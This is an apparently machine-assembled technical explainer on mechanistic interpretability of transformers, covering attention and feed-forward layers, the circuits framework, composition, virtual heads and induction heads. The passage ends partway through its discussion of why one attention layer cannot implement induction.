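# What transformer components do: induction heads, feed-forward layers as key-value memories, and the circuits framework

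## The parts of a transformer and the ways to study what they do

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by repeatedly passing information between positions in the sequence. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training adjusts a model's weights, often billions of numbers, until it predicts text well, and nobody decides in advance what any group of weights should do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do by examining the model's internal computations as well as its outputs. Its best-known accounts of particular components are a mathematical framework that splits a model into circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that carry out a task together; a description of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns; and an interpretation of feed-forward layers as memories.

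### One sentence through the model

A decoder-only transformer, the kind behind current chat assistants, predicts each next piece of text from what precedes it. Given the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the", a tokeniser first cuts the text into five tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The embedding matrix holds one vector of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector for each of the five. Older models then add a second vector to mark the token's position. Most current ones instead apply the position inside the attention calculation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026).

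The vector at each position is the start of the residual stream, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

Each layer has two stages. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head multiplies the stream at the current position $i$ by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at every position $j$ up to $i$ by another to get keys. The match between query and key sets how much weight position $j$ receives:

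$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Once the weights are fixed, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head moves between positions. At the final "the", for example, one head might put most of its weight on "sat" and add information about the verb there. All the heads in a layer work in parallel, and the layer sums their outputs.

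The feed-forward layer comes next. It acts on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Here $f$ is a non-linear function, in the simplest case one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit is a neuron. It has an input vector, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current stream, and an output vector, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to that response. (Many sources call this layer the MLP or FFN.)

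After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are called logits, and a final softmax converts them into probabilities. If the vocabulary contained only "mat", "floor" and "moon", with logits of 4, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 71%, 26% and 4%. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

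Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all heads and feed-forward layers. The formulas above leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the stream before each component, but for a given input, researchers can still use the sum to calculate how much a single head contributed directly to the logit for "mat". The head also affects this logit indirectly by changing the input to every later layer, and this indirect effect can be larger.

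In the standard design, most of the weights are in the feed-forward layers. An attention stage has four $d \times d$ matrices across all its heads, or $4d^2$ parameters. A feed-forward layer usually has $4d$ neurons, which gives it two $d \times 4d$ matrices, or $8d^2$ parameters. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studies a 16-layer model with $d = 1024$, which has roughly 4.2 million attention parameters and 8.4 million feed-forward parameters per layer. Newer models depart from these proportions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several variants: Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, and a gated feed-forward layer with a third matrix, while DeepSeek-V3 divides its feed-forward layers into many "experts" and uses only some of them for each token.

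### What a claim of specialisation asserts

A claim that a component specialises links it to a function over some range of inputs, for instance "this head finds the verb that belongs to an object". Such a claim can have four meanings of different strength, and researchers do not always make clear which they intend.

The weakest claim about a component's function is correlation, which means that the component is active, or attends in a certain pattern, when the function is needed. Sufficiency means that the component can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model's contribution. Necessity means that the behaviour gets worse without the component. The strongest claim is specificity, which means that the component does this and nothing else.

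Barez and colleagues define scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems in a task. Without a certain group of heads it still solves 60%, so the necessity score is $1 - 60/80 = 0.25$. With only that group active it solves 72%, so the sufficiency score is $72/80 = 0.9$. The heads are nearly sufficient but not very necessary, which happens when other components can do the same job. Removing the heads lowers accuracy on this task by 20 points. If it also lowers accuracy on two unrelated tasks by 15 and 5 points, the specificity score is the target task's share of the total drop, $20/(20+15+5) = 0.5$. This score depends on which control tasks the researchers included, so a high score cannot prove that a component does nothing else.

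Barez and colleagues report that, in practice, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Papers are often worded more confidently than that. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers that used causal language and found that none had a dedicated section on the assumptions that would justify it. That sample was small and hand-picked, but a second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, had similar results, although its exact counts depended on the coding rules.

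### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of study recur in this field. The last column of the table gives what each can establish on its own.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | Multiply trained matrices together and look for structure, without running any text | What a component is able to compute, though not how much the model relies on it |
| Observing activations | Run text through the model and record attention weights or neuron activity | Correlation with a function |
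| Varying training | Change the data or architecture, or compare snapshots taken during training | Whether a component and an ability appear together, and whether blocking one blocks the other |
| Ablation | Remove a component's contribution and measure the damage | Necessity, given everything that remains |
| Activation patching | Copy an internal activation from one input's run into another's | Which components carry the difference between the two inputs |
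| Weight editing | Alter particular weights and test which outputs change | That the site gives control over a behaviour, which is less than showing that the behaviour normally originates there |
| Cross-model comparison | Repeat a measurement on other sizes, families or training runs | How far a finding generalises |

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. The simplest version sets the output to zero, but later layers may never have received such an input in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the component's function. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, which removes what is particular to the current input and keeps what is typical.

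Activation patching uses a pair of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt). Researchers run the model on both, copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour can survive without the original activation.

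*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a toy example in which these two tests produce different results for the same circuit. An attention head detects the word "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines that information with the word "Peace". Corrupting any one of the parts (either word's embedding, the head or the neuron) breaks the behaviour, so all of them appear necessary. Restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run identifies only the neuron, because neither the head nor either word can activate it without the others. A researcher who ran only the second test would miss most of the circuit.

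Papers do not all use "sufficient" in the same way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses it to mean only that intervening on a component shifts the average output. Under that definition, patching does not establish that the component is necessary or that it is the only route to the behaviour. Necessity is instead a claim about what would have happened on a specific input. This definition of sufficiency is much weaker than one that requires running the component with the rest of the model switched off, so two papers can both report a "sufficient" component and have shown quite different things.

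### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's improvement from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Induction heads are well known in large part because of a proposed link to in-context learning. Researchers have measured in-context learning in two ways.

Few-shot accuracy is how often a model solves a task shown only through examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", the model should continue with "slow". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used ten such pairs followed by a test item.

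Token-loss difference compares how well a model predicts late and early tokens in ordinary text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The usual measure is

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and the 500th token of a context. Some earlier papers subtract in the other order and call the result the in-context learning score. A positive value here means that the additional context helped. It can help in ways that have little to do with learning a task, for example because a long article keeps repeating the same names.

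Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference can lead to opposite conclusions about which heads matter more for in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task in the prompt. In models above 345 million parameters, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. A claim that a component "drives in-context learning" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

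### From attention maps to circuits, 2019–2020

Attention heads were the first components to attract this kind of study, largely because their weights are easy to display. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Four heads gave more than half their attention to the previous token. The researchers also treated each head as a classifier whose answer is the word it attends to most. No single head handled syntax as a whole, but one linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left. Other heads that seemed specialized had less of an advantage over such rules. For example, the best head for noun compounds scored 70.4%, against 70.2% for always picking the next word.

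Heads in layers 6 to 10 also directed over half of their attention to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Changing that attention barely affected the output, and Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply. A large attention weight can therefore mean that a head is not performing its function.

By then researchers were already disputing what attention weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design with a single attention stage. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". When they shifted the attention to other words, mainly "was", the prediction stayed the same. Attention weights also correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance.

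Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. On some of the datasets, a model with uniform attention did almost as well as the original (an F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, of 0.960 against 0.964 on news articles), so tests on those datasets could not settle the matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also fed the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, which suggests that the original weights carried information about which words mattered. On one medical dataset, though, the two sets of weights did equally well.

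Attention weights are not arbitrary, but they record only where a head's information comes from. A full account of the head also has to cover what it writes.

Other researchers tested heads by removing them. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models whose encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, had 48 heads. They identified heads that attend to a neighbouring word, heads that follow a grammatical relation and one that attends to the rarest words. They then gave each head a gate that training could close, and penalised open gates. For English to Russian, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and the heads with positional and grammatical roles were the last to be removed. This is good evidence that the roles matter for translation, but weaker evidence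 about how the original model divided work among its heads, because training continued during the pruning and the remaining heads could adapt. Positional heads, for example, began to follow grammatical relations as well, which also counts against the idea that a head has one fixed role.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set heads to zero one at a time in a trained translation model, without letting the model adapt. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of those improved the translation. But when they removed heads together from across the model, performance fell sharply once about 20% were gone. Many heads are dispensable individually because others compensate for their loss, so removing one component at a time tends to understate what it does.

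Later work has treated specialisation and redundancy as compatible. In the simplified mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), certain variants of softmax need roughly one head per hidden feature, and the rest can be removed. The division is less clear in trained language models. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) reviews evidence that a head's effect depends on the context and on the other heads.

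Meanwhile, *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), a study of image-recognition networks, proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that the weights between features form circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. Its evidence came from the connections between neurons, whereas work on attention had mostly relied on measuring activity and removing components. Elhage and colleagues began the first comparable project for language models in 2021, using transformers with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

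## Writing attention as separate circuits: the mathematical framework

Elhage and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of their models because they had made much less progress in understanding them. The resulting models are stacks of attention layers between an embedding and an unembedding, and nearly all their computation is matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues rewrote this computation in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret but would be very slow to run. They applied this approach to models with zero, one and two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer, 64 dimensions per head and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

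### Each head as a separate term

Transformer code usually processes the heads in a layer as a block. Each head $h$ produces a short result vector $r^h$, the code stacks these vectors, and one large output matrix multiplies the stack. Cutting that matrix into one block of columns per head shows that the result is a sum:

$$\left[W_O^{h_1},\, W_O^{h_2},\, \dots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{h_1}\\ r^{h_2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

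Heads in the same layer therefore work independently, and each adds its own output to the residual stream.

The formula for a single head's output becomes more compact once $W_O$ and $W_V$ stand together:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x$$

Here $x$ is the set of residual stream vectors, one per position, and the attention pattern $A$ is the table of attention weights $A_{ij}$. The matrix $W_V$ compresses a stream vector from $d$ numbers to $d_{\text{head}}$, and $W_O$ expands the result back to $d$. The tensor product $\otimes$ means that $A$ mixes information between positions, while $W_O W_V$ transforms the vector at every position in the same way. If a head at the final "the" gives "sat" a weight of 0.9 and "cat" a weight of 0.1, it adds $0.9\,W_OW_V x_{\text{sat}} + 0.1\,W_OW_V x_{\text{cat}}$ to the stream at that position.

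The attention pattern has a similar compact form:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x\right)$$

If $x$ has one column per position, then $x^T$, its transpose, has one row per position. Entry $(i,j)$ of the product is the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, and softmax acts on each row. (The formula omits the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, which $W_Q$ can absorb.)

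The head's four matrices appear only in two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ would change every query and key without changing the head's behaviour, so the products are more informative than the separate matrices. The first product gives the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second gives the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token.

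Elhage and colleagues describe running the model twice to show that it makes sense to study the two circuits separately. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses them. In an attention-only model without normalisation, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the non-linearity is in computing the attention patterns.

### Virtual weights and the choice of coordinates

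Every component starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix and ends by adding its output to the stream. Researchers can therefore calculate a direct connection between any two components, however many layers separate them. The earlier component writes through $W_{\text{out}}$ and the later one reads through $W_{\text{in}}$, so the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ gives the virtual weights between them. If this product is close to zero, the later component receives almost nothing directly from the earlier one. This can easily happen between attention heads, because each uses only a small part of the stream.

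Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. They therefore expected the stream's values to be unusually hard to interpret, and preferred to work with virtual weights.

The individual coordinates of the stream also have no special role in the architecture. Suppose that $R$ is a rotation. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation $R^T$. The virtual weights stay the same, because

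$$(W_{\text{in}} R^T)(R\, W_{\text{out}}) = W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$$

The model's predictions are the same even though all the numbers in the stream have changed. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect, say, the 17th number to have a meaning of its own. In the usual terminology, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Neurons do have one, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

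Trained models favour certain coordinates anyway. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream and found 20–60 dimensions with extreme values in a typical layer. The extreme values remained after they altered the normalisation so that it no longer depended on the coordinates. When they rotated the altered model's weights as above, its loss barely changed. Its performance did not depend on the preferred coordinates, so they suspected that the preference came from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each stored number. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum,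 a method that does not favour any set of coordinates. Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a normal distribution, rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent, though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The original argument is correct about what a transformer can compute, but it does not predict which of many equivalent sets of weights training will produce.

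### From bigrams to skip-trigrams

With no layers at all, a model only embeds a token and immediately unembeds it:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, and $T$ a table with one logit for every pair of current and next token. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another.

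Adding one attention layer puts a new factor between the two matrices. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the product:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E) = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E + \sum_h A^h\otimes\big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

$\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The product on the left has one factor per stage of the model. Path expansion rewrites it as the sum on the right, which has one term per route from the input tokens to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which is the entire zero-layer model. In larger models this path tends to handle bigrams that general grammatical rules do not predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each of the other terms belongs to one head.

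Including the embedding and unembedding expresses both circuits in terms of tokens. The QK circuit becomes $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$, a table of how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The OV circuit becomes $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, a table of how much each attended token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Together, one entry from each table forms a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "source … destination, output". For example, one head raises the logit of "nes" after "K" when "Israel" appears earlier, which helps spell "Knesset".

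Much of what the one-layer heads do is simple copying. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the probability of those same tokens. Some copying heads partly specialise in words that are tokenised differently without a leading space. The name "Ralph" is usually one token when a space precedes it, but can split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Such a head can attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

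The separation into two circuits also causes predictable errors. A head's effect on an output token is the product of two numbers, one that depends on the source and destination and another that depends on the source and output. Suppose a head gives "keep" half its attention from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit adds 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay" when it attends fully to "keep". The head then adds 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" after either word. This makes the correct phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, but it adds just as much to the logits for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on the destination word. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. They did not measure how much the errors harm prediction, and other heads or the direct path may partly correct them.

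Skip-trigrams are an incomplete description of a one-layer model, however, because tokens compete for attention. Shlegeris (2023), in *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, gives an example with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter. Knowing any one of the earlier letters leaves the odds at 50:50, so no sum of skip-trigrams can solve it. Two attention heads can:

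- The first head attends almost entirely to B if B is present, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D.
- The second head attends to A if A is present, and writes nothing. Otherwise it writes F for C and T for D.

The effect of C on the first head depends on whether B is present to draw attention away from C. Shlegeris concludes that researchers cannot understand an attention weight without considering the other weights and the texts the model runs on. In a reply, Chris Olah, who led work on the framework, agreed that such competition occurs and compared it to proteins that block one another from binding. He still regarded skip-trigrams as the right units. The original paper mentions the competition in a footnote. Shlegeris reports only an informal investigation of how well skip-trigrams describe real one-layer models, which found that they do so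 "somewhat but not excellently".

### Testing whether a head copies

A table with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns has 2.5 billion entries, so nobody can check by eye whether a head mainly copies. Elhage and colleagues looked for a summary in the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales:

$$Mv = \lambda v$$

The scaling factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. When $M$ is a head's OV circuit, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, such as a group of plural nouns. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is a form of copying. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, and inspecting their largest weights also suggested that they copy.

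The researchers treated this as strong evidence, not as proof. All of a matrix's eigenvalues can be positive even though some tokens lower their own logits. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2\\ 3 & 4\end{bmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here $-1 + 4 = 3$, so when they are positive, tokens raise their own logits on average.

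Copying also has no settled definition. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues observed heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms without reproducing any particular word. Other possible tests include examining the diagonal directly or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, but the researchers were not convinced that any of these fully captures the idea.

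### Three kinds of composition

In a model with two layers, a head in the second layer receives the original embedding $x_i$ plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote, $u_i$. Its attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ therefore has four parts:

$$(x_i+u_i)^T W_{QK}(x_j+u_j) = x_i^TW_{QK}x_j + u_i^TW_{QK}x_j + x_i^TW_{QK}u_j + u_i^TW_{QK}u_j$$

The first part is the same as in a one-layer model. In the second, an earlier head has affected the query (Q-composition). In the third, an earlier head has affected the key (K-composition), and the fourth combines the two. V-composition occurs outside this formula, when the second-layer head moves information that an earlier head already moved.

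Q- and K-composition both change where the later head attends. For example, if an earlier head has recorded at each position which token came before it, a later head can search for positions by their preceding token. Induction heads depend on this. Elhage and colleagues consider composition the main advantage of a second layer, since without it a two-layer model would just have more heads for skip-trigrams.

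To measure K-composition between an early head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is large when the earlier head writes to directions that the later head's keys depend on. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ instead of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ itself, and the score for V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. The researchers then subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shape.

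The original figure in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" showed only one significant kind of composition in the two-layer model. One first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, had strong K-composition with several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. Most other heads appeared to work alone.

The figure was wrong because of a bug in the code for multiplying large matrices. The eigenvalues of $AB$ and $BA$ are the same apart from zeros, so programmers can often reorder a product to compute them faster. The code applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, which reordering can change. For example, if $A = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$ and $B=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$, then $AB$ has norm 0 and $BA$ has norm 1. By accident, the reordered quantity measured how much a later head's query used the same directions as the earlier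 head's output. This overlap is distinctive of induction heads, so the figure highlighted their connections and hid others.

The corrected figure still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, and the central finding still holds. The figure also shows more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads depend on a second head, which attends to the last several tokens. In the same exchange with Shlegeris, Olah wrote that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in this model, a model they had chosen because it seemed to be the simplest available case.

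Even without the bug, the composition score is an imperfect measure. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that it gives most weight to the few directions in which a matrix has its largest effects, and changes substantially under a common simplification of the weights. Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from, regardless of the size of the weights. They compared the two measures on another two-layer attention-only model. The projection kernel was high between the strongest induction head and each of two previous-token heads, and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs, and was noisier overall.

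The choice of measure matters in larger models too. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, the two measures of K-composition had a rank correlation of 0.844. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation was −0.110. Selecting only extreme pairs tends to lower a correlation, so this figure exaggerates the disagreement, but the highest-ranked pairs are still quite different under the two measures. Both measures use only weights, so neither can establish that the model relies on a connection when it processes text.

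### Virtual attention heads

V-composition is different from the other two kinds because its result acts like another head. If head $h_1$ moves information and head $h_2$ moves it again, the combined effect is

$$\left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right)\otimes\left(W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\right)$$

This has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause could combine with one that finds the previous clause. Virtual heads are also numerous, since a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and many more chains of three or more.

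Removing virtual heads is difficult because they exist only in the expanded equations, and no single activation corresponds to them. The researchers found a way to do it by running the model repeatedly:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path now affects the prediction.
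3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The prediction now includes the direct path and individual heads, but no chains.
4. Repeat to include chains of two heads, then three, and so on.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what chains of that length add. In the two-layer model, chains of two heads added little beyond the direct path and individual heads, and the second-layer heads mattered most. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the test measures only V-composition. Any effect of Q- or K-composition on where heads attend is already included in the saved patterns, so the result gives no reason to doubt the importance of K-composition.

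Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. This is still hard to check because, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two points. When they traced attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, they avoided the problem by breaking the calculation up at every layer. Heads also may not be the right units to combine. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the attention weights of a small model into learned components, and some of the value components it examines are spread over several heads. That work does not yet include a search for structures like virtual heads across layers.

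### What the framework leaves out

The framework's largest gap is that it leaves out feed-forward layers, which hold most of a standard transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues thought their methods could explain less than a third of the parameters, since many attention heads interact with feed-forward layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also leaves out layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from each stream vector, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies learned adjustments. All of this except the division can be absorbed into neighbouring weights. The division depends on the input, so it scales every path through that point by a factor that varies from one text to the next. This makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers.

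In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt accepts that layers add their outputs to the stream, but argues that researchers cannot infer much from this in a full transformer. If they add a vector at one layer, every later layer receives a changed input and responds non-linearly, so they cannot predict the final effect from the addition alone. The objection does not affect the equations for attention-only models with fixed patterns, but methods that add vectors to the stream of a complete model need their own experimental support.

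Many current models also use the rotary method, which transforms queries and keys according to their positions. As Kamath and colleagues note, attention scores then depend on positional information that is not in the stream, so a single $W_{QK}$ no longer describes the head completely.

Even where the equations are exact, their size limits what people can learn from them. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a huge linear regression or a large database. They know what every number does and how the answer follows from the numbers, but there are too many to keep in mind. They say that whether they have "fully understood" the model depends on what one means by the phrase.

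Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, later tested how useful it is to read these numbers directly. They trained a one-layer model with a feed-forward layer and no normalisation, replaced the feed-forward layer with a close approximation built from more interpretable features, and wrote out all the virtual weights. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raised the model's score for "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Such weights arise because the model has to fit many connections into a small stream, and strengthening a useful one can create others by accident.

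Across the whole model, the size of a weight was a poor guide to whether it helped prediction, because large weights were sometimes useful and sometimes harmful. This is a problem for the search for skip-trigrams, which started from the largest entries in the tables. Turner and colleagues had more success when they ranked weights by their average effect on the model's output over real text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. However, they estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would still take about 2.4% of the weights, or roughly 8 million numbers, which is nearly three times as many as the original model has parameters.

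## How an induction head works

When token A reappears in a text where it was earlier followed by token B, an induction head like those in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues raises the logit of B. This helps predict names that the tokeniser splits into pieces. In an example from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 gives "athan" a much higher probability after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" than after "N" alone.

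### The algorithm on five tokens

Take the sequence A B C D A, which should continue with B. Two heads in different layers produce the prediction:

1. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and writes that token's identity into the stream. The stream at B now contains both B and a record that A came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its keys from these records (K-composition). The key at B therefore represents A, the key at C represents B, and so on.
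3. The induction head's query at the final position represents the current token, A. It matches the key at B.
4. The OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of B.

The keys are shifted by one position, so a search for A finds the token after A. If the previous-token head attends only to the preceding position, it writes $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}x_{j-1}$ at position $j$, where $x$ is a token's embedding. The induction head's score between the current position $i$ and position $j$ then includes the term

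$$s_{ij} = x_i^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. The token at $j$ does not affect this term. It matters only once the head attends to $j$ and the OV circuit copies the token there.

Suppose the score is 5 at B and 0 at the other four positions. The attention on B is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+4} = \frac{148.4}{152.4} \approx 0.97$$

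If the OV circuit adds 4 to a token's logit at full attention, 97% attention raises the logit of B by about 3.9. This makes B nearly 50 times as likely as before, relative to any token that is not in the sequence. A longer text requires a larger score. Against 1,000 positions with a score of 0, a score of 5 would get only 13% of the attention, and reaching 97% again would require a score of about 10.5.

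The residual stream at B has to hold both A and B and keep them distinct. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined similar two-layer models in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). In those models, the previous-token head copied A into a separate set of directions in the stream, and the induction head's QK circuit mapped A back for the comparison.

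Attention weights sum to one, so an induction head must attend somewhere even when the current token is new. Elhage and colleagues found that it then attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, observed the same behavior in GPT-2 small. They also found that scores in real heads are less clear-cut than 5 and 0, because positions near the correct one also get somewhat raised scores.

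### Why one attention layer cannot do this

An induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text, whereas the copying heads of a one-layer model depend on statistics learned in training. An induction head can therefore complete a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training.

In a single layer, a key depends only on its own token and position. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) puts it, B and the second A "initially have no shared information". The sequence A B C D A should continue with B, while C B A D A should continue with D. Without positional information, the final A attends to the same five tokens in both cases, with the same scores and values, so a one-layer model must make the same prediction.

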